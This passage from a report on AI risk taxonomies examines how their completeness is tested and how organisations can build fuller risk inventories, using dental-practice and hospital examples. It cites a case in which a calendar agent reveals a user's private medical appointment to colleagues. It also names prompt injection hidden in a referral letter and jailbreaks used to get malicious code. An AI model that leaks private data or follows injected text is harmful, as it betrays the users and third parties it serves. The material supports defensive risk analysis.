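| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
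| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The clearest gap is on malicious use, between the risks developers list and the incidents that occur. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents, including one in which criminals used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. One model card came close to this risk by listing "outputs realistic faces", but that entry describes a capability, without mentioning how anyone might use it. Rao and colleagues recommend that every entry state the situation in which harm could occur. They also say researchers overlook malicious use, but the gap between 17% and 22% is fairly modest.

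The low incident figures for social harm and overreliance are weak evidence that these harms are rare, because the database relies on media reports. A newspaper is more likely to cover a deepfake scam than a nurse who gradually stops checking an AI system's answers. Rao and colleagues make a similar point about slow, systemic harms and consider researchers' attention to them justified.

The developers' column has different weaknesses. The study is better evidence of what developers emphasise than of what they know, because the percentages in each column have to add up to 100. A developer who writes at length about bias therefore lowers the share of every other category without neglecting any of them. The comparison also counts duplicates, so a widely copied card affects the results much more than an original one.

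### Are social effects too broad for engineers?

An engineer who finds "increased inequality" on a checklist for the dental assistant can't write a test for it or fix it quickly. Such entries may also make it harder to find the ones the engineer can act on. Piorkowski and colleagues note that some risk collections contain thousands of entries and warn that the complexity of the subject could overwhelm someone trying to identify the risks of a particular use.

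The Code's history gives this objection some support. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts also named infringements of fundamental rights as a risk, but the final version names only four risks. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the chapter's chairs say they wrote it assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. A short list lets those companies test each named risk thoroughly. Fundamental rights remain among the broader types of risk that providers must consider.

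The objection is strongest for an engineer's checklist and much weaker for a taxonomy that a whole organisation uses. The dental practice's owner can decide whether to retrain receptionists, and a regulator can act when one supplier dominates a market. Engineers can also work on some broad effects, such as energy use per answer, which Weidinger and colleagues include among the things that evaluators can measure at the capability layer.

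A checklist for engineers can leave out employment and power if the exclusion is stated. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) declares a different exclusion, noting in bold type that it considers only failures that are "multi-agent in nature" and treats single-agent failures as background. Ziosi and colleagues also recommend that a risk register document its scope and assumptions.

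Such a statement takes one sentence, so keeping the list short is not a good reason to omit it. It is more useful if it also names who will deal with the excluded risks. If the assistant's supplier writes "effects on employment are outside our scope; each practice should assess them", the dental practice's owner at least learns that nobody else has assessed those effects.

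## How completeness is tested

A company can declare only the exclusions it knows about, so researchers look for risks it hasn't thought of by comparing its taxonomy with an outside reference set, such as other taxonomies, an official list, or incident reports. The result is usually a coverage figure, the share of items in the reference set for which the taxonomy has a category. This figure can change a great deal with a different reference set or a different rule for what counts as a match.

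### Comparing a taxonomy with many others

The obvious reference set is MIT's collection of 1,725 risks from 74 documents, described in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched academic databases in April 2024 and consulted experts, which gave them 17,288 records, of which 43 qualified. By December 2025 they had added another 31 documents that people recommended.

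To sort the risks, they tried to place each one in an existing taxonomy of language-model risks. When some didn't fit, they changed or added categories, repeating this until every relevant risk had a place. Attacks on AI systems and competition between developers were among the risks that didn't fit at first. The final version has seven domains, such as "misinformation", divided into 24 subdomains.

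Slattery and colleagues then checked which subdomains each document mentioned. The median document mentioned 8 of the 24, and none mentioned them all. The highest count was 20 (83%), in a 2024 catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues. Only 7% of the documents mentioned risks from AI systems interacting with one another, and only 3% mentioned AI welfare, the risk that people mistreat a system able to feel pleasure or pain.

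The table gives a few of the scores. NIST's entry is its 2024 profile of generative AI risks, not its separate taxonomy of attacks. Two of the other taxonomies come from studies of real incidents. Li and colleagues studied 499 incidents, and Stanley and Lettie studied 135, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

| Document | Domains covered (of 7) | Subdomains covered (of 24) |
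|---|---|---|
| Gipiškis and colleagues, 2024 | 7 | 20 |
| IBM's catalogue, 2025 | 7 | 16 |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | 7 | 15 |
| NIST's generative AI profile, 2024 | 7 | 10 |
| Stanley and Lettie, 2024 | 5 | 6 |
| Hammond and colleagues, 2025 | 1 | 1 |

A document gets credit for a whole domain if it includes just one risk from it, so domain coverage is much higher than subdomain coverage and, reported alone, can make a taxonomy look more complete than it is. On average, the documents cover 67% of the domains and about a third of the subdomains. NIST's profile covers every domain but fewer than half of the subdomains.

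The reference set also changes. In 2024, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported average coverage of 34% of the first edition's 23 subdomains. The highest score was 70%, for a paper by Gabriel and colleagues. The later edition added a 24th subdomain, for risks from interacting AI systems. Gabriel's paper covers 16 subdomains, so its score fell from 70% to 67% without any change to the paper.

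A taxonomy could therefore have scored 100% in 2024 without any entry for interacting agents. A pool of taxonomies contains only the risks that at least one of its documents mentions, so if all 74 omit a risk, every score is too high. The collection's growth is more reassuring, because it has gained more than 900 risks since the first edition while the number of subdomains has risen by only one. This suggests that the categories are fairly stable, though the same would happen if they were broad enough to fit almost any risk.

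Some subdomains are very broad. "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" covers data poisoning, jailbreaking, flawed software libraries, network attacks and weaknesses in graphics processors. A taxonomy with one entry on data poisoning gets the same credit for that subdomain as one that also has entries for passwords, agent memory and suppliers. Slattery and colleagues deliberately left out documents about one kind of risk, and the 74 documents don't include ENISA's asset report, MITRE ATLAS or OWASP's list for agents. The taxonomies' scores are good evidence that most cover only part of the subject, but they give almost no information about whether a taxonomy would have helped the dental practice find its old password.

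A low score isn't necessarily a criticism. Hammond and colleagues' report scores 1 out of 24 because it covers only interacting AI systems, a subject that 93% of the documents leave out. The scores don't distinguish a document that states a narrow scope, as this one does, from one that omits subjects without saying so.

The marking is also open to dispute. NIST's profile has an area called "information security", but the MIT table doesn't list the profile as covering attacks on AI systems. This is probably because a risk that fits several subdomains is counted only in the most relevant one, and the coders may have put NIST's area under cyberattacks that use AI. One person coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether outsiders would make the same choices.

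### Causes marked "Other"

MIT's second taxonomy sorts the same risks by cause, using three questions. Each has two main answers and a third called "Other".

| Question | Main answers | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes the risk? | Human 38%, AI 42% | 20% |
| Is the outcome intended? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35% | 30% |
| When does it happen? | Before release 13%, after release 62% | 25% |

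These figures come from the supplement. The paper's main text gives 21% instead of 20% for the first "Other".

The receptionist's change to the leaflet counts as human, intentional and after release. The nurse who gradually stops checking the assistant's answers is harder to place, because the risk comes from a person and an AI system together. For the first question, "Other" includes such interactions, but also any risk whose cause was unclear in the original document. Half of the entries on loss of human agency are labelled "Other". An analyst can't tell from the label whether a risk has a mixed cause or was just described vaguely.

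About 8% of the risks are "Other" on all three questions, which gives an analyst no clue about what to look for.

### What laws and policies cover

Researchers can test laws in the same way. MIT and CSET researchers have mapped more than 1,000 laws, bills, standards and similar documents to several taxonomies, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). For the risk mapping, a language model rated how well each document covered each of MIT's subdomains.

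In the MIT AI Risk Repository, the five risks that the most documents cover are attacks on AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, privacy, and lack of transparency. The five that the fewest documents cover are AI welfare, interacting AI systems, the devaluation of human work and culture, concentration of power, and environmental harm.

Laws and taxonomies share only some of their gaps. Both rarely cover AI welfare or interacting systems. But 41% of MIT's 74 documents mention concentration of power and 38% mention environmental harm, more than the 34% that mention attacks on AI systems. Legislators seem to prefer risks that already have an established body of law, such as privacy. A company that used only current laws as its reference set would favor the same risks.

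Most of the documents are American proposals in English rather than laws in force, so the results don't represent rules worldwide. The language model also tended to overrate texts that contained governance-related language. The high ranking of "governance failure" is therefore doubtful, since nearly every law contains such language.

### Comparing a taxonomy with one official list

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, used a much shorter reference set, the twelve risk areas in NIST's generative AI profile. They work for Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, and their taxonomy has 70 subcategories. They looked for each NIST risk area in the taxonomy because they recognised a limit in their other test, which compared the taxonomy's main categories with 18 other frameworks. That test couldn't reveal missing categories, because its table had rows only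 for categories already in the taxonomy.

They chose the profile because it is short, recent and authoritative, and sorts risks in much the same way as Eticas does. It also has no link with Eticas, so a good result would not be self-serving. MIT's collection would have been harder to use. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that the same risk can appear there several times in different words, so the figure of 1,725 isn't a count of distinct risks.

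Eticas covered seven of NIST's areas directly and four partly. It had no category for the twelfth, intellectual property. To turn this into a percentage, someone has to decide how much a partial match is worth. If each one counts as *w*, coverage is

(7 + 4*w*) ÷ 12

| Value of a partial match | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 ÷ 12 | 58% |
| Half | 9 ÷ 12 | 75% |
| Full | 11 ÷ 12 | 92% |

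All three percentages describe the same taxonomy accurately, but a buyer who saw only "92% coverage" would get a very different impression from one who saw only "58%". The percentages also give every area equal weight, so leaving out intellectual property lowers them as much as leaving out chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues report the counts and identify what the taxonomy leaves out, which is more informative than any of the percentages. They explain that the taxonomy covers leaks of confidential business information but not copyright and patent questions, which an audit of a system cannot measure. A user therefore knows to look elsewhere for those. They call this policy "named gaps over weak matches".

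Eticas assessed the completeness of its own taxonomy, and it sells audits based on that taxonomy, an interest the paper discloses. Outsiders can't fully repeat the assessment because only 32 of the 70 subcategories are public.

The short reference set also limits the test. NIST's profile covers 10 of MIT's 24 subdomains, so a taxonomy that matched the profile exactly would score 100% on this test and 42% on MIT's. The profile has no area for agents, so the test can't assess the quality of Eticas's category for them.

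### Comparing a taxonomy with incidents

Reports of real harm are an attractive reference set because they don't depend on which risks other taxonomies include. Huwyler tested a nine-category taxonomy on 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database and was able to classify all of them.

A perfect score on a sample doesn't rule out misfits elsewhere. Suppose a share *p* of all incidents fits none of the nine categories. As with repeated attempts at prompt injection, the chance that 133 incidents chosen at random include no misfit is (1 − *p*)¹³³. Setting that chance to 5% gives

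*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/133) ≈ 0.022

If more than about 2.2% of incidents were unclassifiable, a test like Huwyler's would have less than a 5% chance of finding no unclassifiable incidents. This makes 2.2% the 95% upper bound on their share.

That bound is valid only if the 133 incidents are a random sample of the ones that matter, are independent of one another, and were all filed correctly by Huwyler using categories settled in advance. Each of these conditions is open to doubt. The database's media reports cover few quiet failures inside companies. Huwyler also used the same database to decide which threats to emphasise, so the taxonomy may have been partly fitted to the incidents used to test it. The paper also describes the sample inconsistently. In one passage, the incidents date from 2019 to 2025 and the most common problems are unreliable outputs and bias. In another, they date from May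 to November 2025 and 61% are classed as misuse.

Independence is hard to judge because nobody has settled what counts as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) asks whether a repeated failure should count once or many times. If, hypothetically, the 133 reports covered only 60 separate events, the upper bound would rise to 4.9%.

A more basic problem is that broad categories pass this test easily. Huwyler's "misuse" covers any unintended, unethical or malicious use of an AI system. A nearly useless taxonomy with two headings, "deliberate" and "not deliberate", would also have classified all 133 incidents, with the same upper bound of 2.2%.

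Classifying the incidents under Huwyler's 53 narrower threats would have been a stricter test, particularly if a second person had also classified them independently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. An even stricter test would avoid hindsight by giving the taxonomy to a manager who hasn't heard about the incident, asking for a list of risks, and checking whether the incident's cause is on it.

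Another way to avoid forcing incidents into broad categories is to hide those categories from the labeller. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about AI in their annual reports, uses ten fixed risk categories. To check them, the researchers gave a language model 100 passages about AI risk and had it invent its own labels without seeing the ten categories. The model successfully labelled 96 passages and produced 107 labels, many of them near-duplicates such as "AI fraud exposure" and "generative AI fraud risk".

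Six themes in these labels matched fixed categories directly. Two more, data governance and model ethics, were close to existing categories, and no remaining group suggested a missing category. This is better evidence of completeness than forcing items into existing categories, because the model could have produced a theme that the researchers lacked. Rao and colleagues instead gave their language model the definitions of existing categories, which works for comparing emphasis but is a poor way to discover a new category.

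The open labelling used only passages that people had already labelled as being about risk, so it left out anything those people failed to recognise as a risk. Four of the ten fixed categories, including environmental impact and national security, never came up, and the researchers acknowledge that the test can't confirm them. The test also covers only what companies choose to tell their shareholders.

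Incident reports also contain only what has already happened and been noticed, so a taxonomy that fits every known incident can still be a poor guide to future ones. The taxonomy that Li and colleagues built from 499 incidents covers only 15 of MIT's 24 subdomains. The missing nine include concentration of power, competition between developers, and AI systems pursuing their own goals. Some of these had few or no public cases at the time.

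### Estimating what two lists both miss

None of these comparisons estimates how many risk sources are missing from every list. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and checking what share of the next catch is marked. The same calculation works for two lists, using the share of risk sources in one that also appear in the other, provided that the lists were compiled independently.

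The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital asks two teams to list the risk sources in its AI system. One team finds 40 and the other finds 30, and 20 of these are on both lists. The first team has therefore found 20 of the second team's 30, or two thirds. If it has also found two thirds of everything there is to find, the total is

40 ÷ (20 ÷ 30) = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together, the lists contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different risk sources, so about ten are missing from both. The hospital doesn't know what those ten are, but it has a reason to ask a third team.

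Small mistakes in matching change the estimate a lot. If the hospital overlooks four of the shared entries because the teams used different names for them, the overlap drops to 16 and the estimate rises from 60 to 75.

Copying makes the estimate too low. Suppose the second team replaces five of its own discoveries with entries from the first team's list. The lists now share 25 entries, and the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 25 = 48. Since they contain 45 different risk sources, only three seem to be missing. If the second team copies all 30 of its entries, the estimate falls to 40 and the first list looks complete. The hospital's actual risks haven't changed, but the overlap between the lists is no longer evidence of how thorough the first team was.

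AI taxonomies often borrow from one another. Slattery and colleagues started theirs from a 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, and MIT's collection includes both that taxonomy and a 2021 version by the same group. Both cover the same 13 subdomains, so the formula gives a total of 13 × 13 ÷ 13 = 13, although the full collection has 24 subdomains.

Lists can also be alike without any copying. IBM's catalogue covers 16 of the subdomains and NIST's profile covers 10, with 9 in common. The estimated total is 16 × 10 ÷ 9, or about 18, again well short of 24. Their writers probably had similar products in mind and read much of the same research. The formula also wrongly assumes that every risk is equally likely to be listed, when a famous risk such as false information is likely to be on both lists and an obscure one on neither.

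The estimate can also be too high when the lists come from specialists in different subjects. If a lawyer lists 40 risk sources, a network engineer lists 30, and they share only five, the estimated total is 240. It would be that high mostly because their jobs differ. An organisation using this method should therefore ask people with similar responsibilities to cover the same scope, and keep them from seeing each other's lists until they have finished.

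### The "other" scenario

Nuclear engineers were arguing about incomplete lists decades before anyone wrote an AI risk taxonomy. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Each answer combines a scenario *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. The risk is the full set of these triplets:

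*R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

For the dental practice, one triplet might be "a former employee alters a leaflet", a 1% chance of this in any year, and one patient falling ill. Kaplan and Garrick object to multiplying probability by damage into a single number, because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance could then get the same number.

The set of risk scenarios depends on who lists them. "On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" gives the example of a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that some people had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching into it was safe, while anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Similarly, a practice manager who has forgotten about an old password will calculate a lower risk than a receptionist who remembers it.

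Critics had raised this problem about the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US assessment of nuclear power. They argued that the real list of scenarios is infinite, that any analysis is finite, and that the dangerous scenarios are the ones nobody has thought of. Some concluded that nobody should build reactors. Kaplan and Garrick accept the argument but reject the conclusion, because an analysis of any alternative to reactors would be just as incomplete.

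Their remedy is to make the list logically complete by adding one more scenario, *N* + 1, called "other", which contains everything not already listed. They admit that this looks like a trick, but it lets people try to estimate the probability of "other" instead of facing a complaint that nobody can answer. Some evidence is always available, because nothing in "other" has happened yet. If it had, it would be on the list under its own name.

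That evidence is weak for a new technology. Suppose the dental assistant has run for three years without causing any unlisted kind of harm. The calculation used for the 133 incidents gives an upper bound of 63% on the chance of such a harm in any one year, which rules out very little. If 1,000 practices had also had no such harm in three years, the bound would fall to about 0.1%. But this assumes that the practices don't all depend on the same model, that staff would notice and report a new kind of harm, and that suppliers haven't changed their models during that time.

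Kaplan and Garrick would use Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability with new evidence, to combine such a record with other knowledge. Nuclear engineers in 1981 could draw on years of experience with similar pumps and valves. A company that has just given an agent access to its email has much less experience to draw on, so its estimate for "other" will depend heavily on judgement.

This makes it impossible to prove that an open-ended taxonomy is complete in any useful sense, however many tests it passes. A single unlisted risk source proves it incomplete. Completeness can be proved when the reference set is finite. An auditor can verify that a taxonomy has an entry for each of NIST's twelve areas, or that a company has considered every part on its bill of materials, but the value of the result depends on the quality of the list of areas or parts.

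Analysts can also use the difficulty of proving completeness as an excuse for leaving out things they know how to assess. Nearly four decades after the 1981 paper, Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, still considered incompleteness the most important criticism of quantitative risk analysis, even in nuclear power, which many regard as its most mature application. He wanted assessments to include sabotage, damaged roads and power lines, and the steps for recovering from an accident. He thought engineers already knew how to do much of this and that "we just choose not to do them", usually because the regulations didn't require it.

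## Building a more complete inventory

Nobody can prove that an open-ended list is complete, but an organisation can build its inventory in an order that makes gaps easier to notice. In a hypothetical example, a hospital gives its wards an AI assistant that retrieves patients' records, drafts the discharge notes that patients take home, and books follow-up appointments. A software firm built the assistant around a language model that it rents from a large developer. A doctor signs every discharge note before the patient leaves.

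A typical data-and-model taxonomy would lead the hospital to write down eight risks:

- poisoned training data
- training data with too few examples of some kinds of patient
- training records that leak through the model's answers
- a stolen copy of the model
- a backdoor in the model
- inputs crafted to cause mistakes
- prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in a referral letter
- false statements in a discharge note

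All eight risks are real, but only the developer holds the training data and weights, so the hospital can do little about the top five except ask questions. The list also leaves out the booking system, the assistant's login and the doctor who signs the notes.

### Ten steps

The procedure below starts from the system and its surroundings. Each row gives one or two examples of what the hospital would add at that step, but a real inventory would have many more.

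| Step | What the hospital does | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare the scope | Covers adult discharges on three wards, up to the follow-up visit | Mistakes that come to light only when the patient is at home |
| 2. List components and suppliers | Names each part, who provides it and who can change it | The developer can replace the model without notice |
| 3. Draw the flows | Draws separate arrows for data and for commands | Text in a letter from outside can affect what the assistant books |
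| 4. Attach weaknesses | Asks what could go wrong at each part and arrow | The assistant's login opens every record in the hospital |
| 5. Cross weaknesses with causes | Considers attackers, mistakes, breakdowns and unintended actions by the assistant | An employee looks up a neighbour; a clerk merges two patients with the same name |
| 6. Add use and organisation | Asks staff to describe a quiet shift and a busy one | Doctors sign notes unread when beds are short |
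| 7. Record harms and who bears them | Writes down who would suffer and how badly | Patients who read little English are least likely to spot a wrong dose |
| 8. List exclusions | States what it leaves out and who will deal with it | Effects on ward clerks' jobs, which the staff committee will assess |
| 9. Keep an "other" entry | Makes a place for surprises | Near misses that fit no entry, which a named nurse collects |
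| 10. Name an owner and a review date | Gives one person responsibility for the list | The deputy medical director reviews it on 1 March, or sooner if the model changes |

The letter from outside is the only addition that clearly overlaps with the original eight risks, because it could contain a prompt injection. The drawing also shows how that injection could affect the booking system, since the assistant receives the letter as data and then sends the system a command. Staff should look hardest for weaknesses wherever outside text can influence a command.

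The hospital states its scope at the start but lists its exclusions near the end, because staff can't decide what to do about the clerks' jobs until someone has raised the subject. A bill of materials with the G7's minimum elements would supply much of the component list, if the software firm were willing to provide one.

No single person could fill in the whole table. Piorkowski and colleagues note that knowledge about an AI system is spread across many people, some of whom leave the project before anyone uses the system. They recommend assessing each part as soon as it is ready, with the people who know it best. They also separate the risks of a model from the risks of its use, so that an organisation can reuse some of its work. If the hospital later had the same model sort its emails, it could keep its entries on the model and reassess only the new use and its setting. This works only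 while the model stays the same, and the hospital can't assume that a rented model will.

Because the case is constructed, the table illustrates the steps but provides no evidence that they find more risks than a good list would.

### Deriving risks from losses

To attach weaknesses to assets, staff still have to think of what could go wrong. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method, gives them a fixed set of questions to ask. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works.

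*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes the method's four steps. Analysts first identify losses, which are violations of something a person or group values, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram the controllers and what each one controls. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a program, and it acts on a process and gets feedback about the result. Next, analysts ask how each action could become unsafe, and finally what circumstances would make it unsafe.

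An action can be unsafe in four ways. For the hospital assistant's action "book a follow-up appointment", they might be:

| How the action becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take it | The assistant drafts the note but books nothing |
| The controller takes it when it shouldn't | It books a visit for another patient with the same name |
| The timing is wrong | The visit falls a week after the patient's tablets run out |
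| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The assistant keeps rebooking whenever the record changes |

The last step could also reveal missing feedback. Suppose the clinic cancels the patient's visit. The booking system notifies the clinic's staff but not the ward, and the patient is already at home. All the software has worked as intended, but the diagram has no feedback arrow from the clinic to anyone who would rebook. The hospital can then require that a named person receive every cancellation and arrange a new visit. A taxonomy of attacks or model failures would be unlikely to produce that entry.

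Rismani and colleagues tried the method on three systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The changes they had to make included counting losses of privacy and creativity as well as injury, and allowing for a component's role to change with the rules around it. The sepsis system only advises doctors, but if a hospital requires them to follow its alarms, it effectively controls what they do. Similarly, if managers at the constructed hospital judge doctors by how fast they sign notes, the assistant's draft may in practice become the final decision.

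Another adaptation concerns capabilities that change after release. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a requirement that if a model's capabilities outgrow its safeguards, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The hospital could apply this by preventing any new version of its rented model from making bookings until someone has tested it.

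The evidence that STPA finds more than other methods is encouraging but limited. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites an earlier application to an AI system in which STPA identified causes that less structured methods may miss. Koessler and Schuett "encourage" AI companies to use STPA but "strongly recommend" taxonomies.

### From a requirement to a rule

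An agent can still break a written requirement. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn such a requirement into a rule that software can enforce. In its example, an agent resolves calendar conflicts. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. This happens without an attacker, and with each tool working as it should.

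Doshi and colleagues start with the people affected, including coworkers who never use the agent. They list what each person values and reverse each value to get a loss, so "privacy" becomes "a leak of private information". They then work out which behaviour would cause the loss and write a requirement against it. They make the requirement precise enough to check, such as "no email may contain data that is private to somebody other than its recipient". Separate software checks each tool request before it runs, so safety doesn't depend on the agent obeying the requirement.

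The software can block an action, require it, allow it without asking, or ask the user to confirm it. The hospital might block any appointment reminder that names the clinic, require a message to the patient after every change, allow routine confirmations, and have a nurse confirm any booking outside the hospital. Asking only about doubtful cases matters because people who see too many warnings stop reading them.

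Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the calendar agent. An automatic checker soon found sequences of actions that leaked private data when the model had no rules, but once the rules were added it found none among all sequences up to a set length. The agent could still reschedule meetings under the rules. The result holds only for the tools and labels in the model. If somebody labels a clinic's name as public, the rule will allow the agent to share it. The method is also better suited to agents with a few fixed tasks, because it is hard to write precise requirements for an agent that can do almost anything.

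STPA takes a lot of skilled work, so organisations may want a language model to do some of it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool. The hazards include a description that somebody has tampered with to steer the analysis, and a report that is emailed with known errors still in it. If the hospital used AI to draft its inventory, it should list that tool as a component too.

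### Estimating a risk in bands

STPA identifies ways harm could happen but doesn't estimate how often it will. Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, estimates the chance of each event in a chain. For a power network, an analyst can combine the known failure rates of generators, cables and transformers.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why a complete inventory is harder to build for AI. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and an update can change how it behaves. The system may also fail in ways its designers did not anticipate. The paper compares assessing an AI system to assessing a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

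Their method therefore starts from broad aspects of a system: its capabilities, its domain knowledge, what its setting allows, and the areas of life it could affect. Assessors trace paths from these aspects to possible harms, and also work backwards from harms. They estimate likelihood and severity in wide bands, often a factor of ten across, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

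Suppose the hospital assistant drafts 10,000 notes a year. Staff think that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 drafts contain a dangerous dose, and that doctors miss between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of those. The number of dangerous notes that reach patients each year is then between

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1

and

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10

The hospital should expect between one dangerous note in ten years and ten in one year. The range spans a factor of 100 because it combines two estimates that are each uncertain by a factor of ten. It is too wide to settle whether the assistant is safe, but it shows the hospital what to measure. A pharmacist could narrow it considerably by checking 1,000 old drafts.

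The calculation doesn't count paths that nobody has traced. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample margin for wholly unexpected risks, and that margin belongs in the hospital's "other" entry.

### Giving one risk several labels

Like the altered leaflet at the dental practice, "doctors sign notes unread" fits several headings, such as overreliance, poor software design and harm to patients. If the hospital files it under only one, anyone who searches under another will miss it.

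Golpayegani and colleagues avoid this with two linked vocabularies. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) defines 56 general concepts, such as "risk source" and "consequence", and 61 relations between them. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) supplies more specific terms to fill them. The hospital could use AIRO's concepts to record the unread notes like this:

| Concept | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI component | The program that drafts discharge notes |
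| AI subject | The patient |
| Risk source | Doctors rely too much on the drafts |
| Vulnerability | A doctor can sign without opening the page of medicines |
| Consequence | The signed note contains a wrong dose |
| Impact | The patient takes too much and falls ill at home |
| Risk control | The doctor must confirm each dose separately |

A program can then find every risk that involves overreliance, or every risk to patients, from the same set of records. Golpayegani and colleagues use such queries to generate the documents the EU AI Act requires.

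One of their worked examples shows why the links matter. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate whether a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Ambiguous questions in its questionnaire could lead to inaccurate scores. Officers can raise a score that looks too low, but according to an outside audit, they mostly trusted the system despite warning signs. Victims could then go without protection. Filing this case under only "poor data" or only "overreliance" would leave out either the failure of the officers' review or the problem with the questionnaire.

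VAIR has 118 terms for the purposes of AI systems but only five for impacts and four for consequences. The hospital could use it to describe what the assistant is for, but would need many of its own terms for the harms. Golpayegani and colleagues tested the vocabularies on an invented exam-monitoring tool and two real cases, which shows that the concepts fit but not that they save time. Reuse by others is some further evidence of their value. Of the 63 works that cite AIRO, 22 reuse it, including IBM's tools for its own risk catalogue. Both vocabularies are now part of the Data Privacy Vocabulary, maintained by a community group at the web standards body W3C, so one set of terms can serve both privacy law and AI law.

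ETSI's ontology similarly defines a threat as a combination of an asset, a threat agent and a harmful action by that agent on that asset. A vulnerability combines a weakness with one or more threats that can exploit it. An analyst who changes the agent from "outsider" to "employee" gets a new threat without describing the asset again. This definition of a threat works less well for accidents such as floods, which don't have a clear agent. AIRO handles accidents more easily by treating threats and hazards as two kinds of risk source.

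Linking the terms in a vocabulary doesn't make it complete. ETSI says most ontologies are incomplete because each covers one field, and gives the potato as an example. A botanist's ontology would link the potato to the tomato, since both are nightshades, but wouldn't connect it to poutine, a Canadian dish of chips, cheese curds and gravy. Similarly, a security ontology could describe the assistant's login perfectly without connecting it to the shortage of beds.

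### Cisco's combined scheme

In Cisco's framework, Chang and colleagues instead join two lists that organisations usually keep apart. One covers attacks and has 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. The other has 25 categories of harmful content, such as hate speech, scams and unauthorised medical advice. Cisco also provides separate lists of 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol and 22 to the supply chain, and links each threat to the main list of attacks.

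Joining the two lists is useful because attackers often use a technique from one to produce a harm from the other. For example, an attacker might use a jailbreak to get a model to write malicious code. A security team that tests only for break-ins and a content team that tests only ordinary requests could both miss this. With a combined list, testers can try each technique against each kind of content, although 40 techniques and 25 categories make 1,000 combinations to test.

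The scheme gives each technique one main objective, though Chang and colleagues acknowledge that many techniques serve several. For example, they file "detection evasion" under supply chain compromise, even though it helps an attacker with nearly every objective. A hospital worried about stolen records might read only the entries under data theft and miss it. Allowing several labels for each technique would solve this problem.

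### Trials with users

Few studies have tested whether such tools help people find risks. An early one tested ThreatFinderAI, which von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) describe in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*. A user draws a system using symbols from a set of 72 for AI assets, taken from ENISA's work. The tool then looks up threats to each asset in catalogues from ENISA, OWASP and MITRE, and the user decides which ones apply.

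Four experts first drew up their own list of 44 threats to a real platform for sharing clinical data. Seven other people, none of whom reported any knowledge of cybersecurity, then used the tool on the same platform. According to the experts, four of the seven found all the relevant threats: two data scientists, a software graduate and a pharmacist who knew little about AI. The claim in the paper's summary that "participants effectively identified all potential threats" is therefore overstated, because the other three missed some.

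The tool's catalogue held 96 threats, including all 44 that the experts had found. A user who accepted every suggestion could therefore have listed all the experts' threats without understanding any of them. Participants had to discard less relevant threats, but the paper doesn't report how many they kept. The study also had no comparison group working from a plain list. The result suggests that good prompts can help beginners, but doesn't show how much. Von der Assen and colleagues accept that the experts' list could also have had gaps.

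In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) later applied ThreatFinderAI and two other methods to a small company's software, which uses language models to read customers' emails and write market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's list of ten risks for language-model applications. The three methods found different threats, and support was weakest for supply chains and for security problems that involve people. One method organises its whole analysis around datasets, models and inputs.

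Seven of the company's developers also rated the methods, but only after reading a report on the results, so their answers don't show how well they would have managed by themselves.

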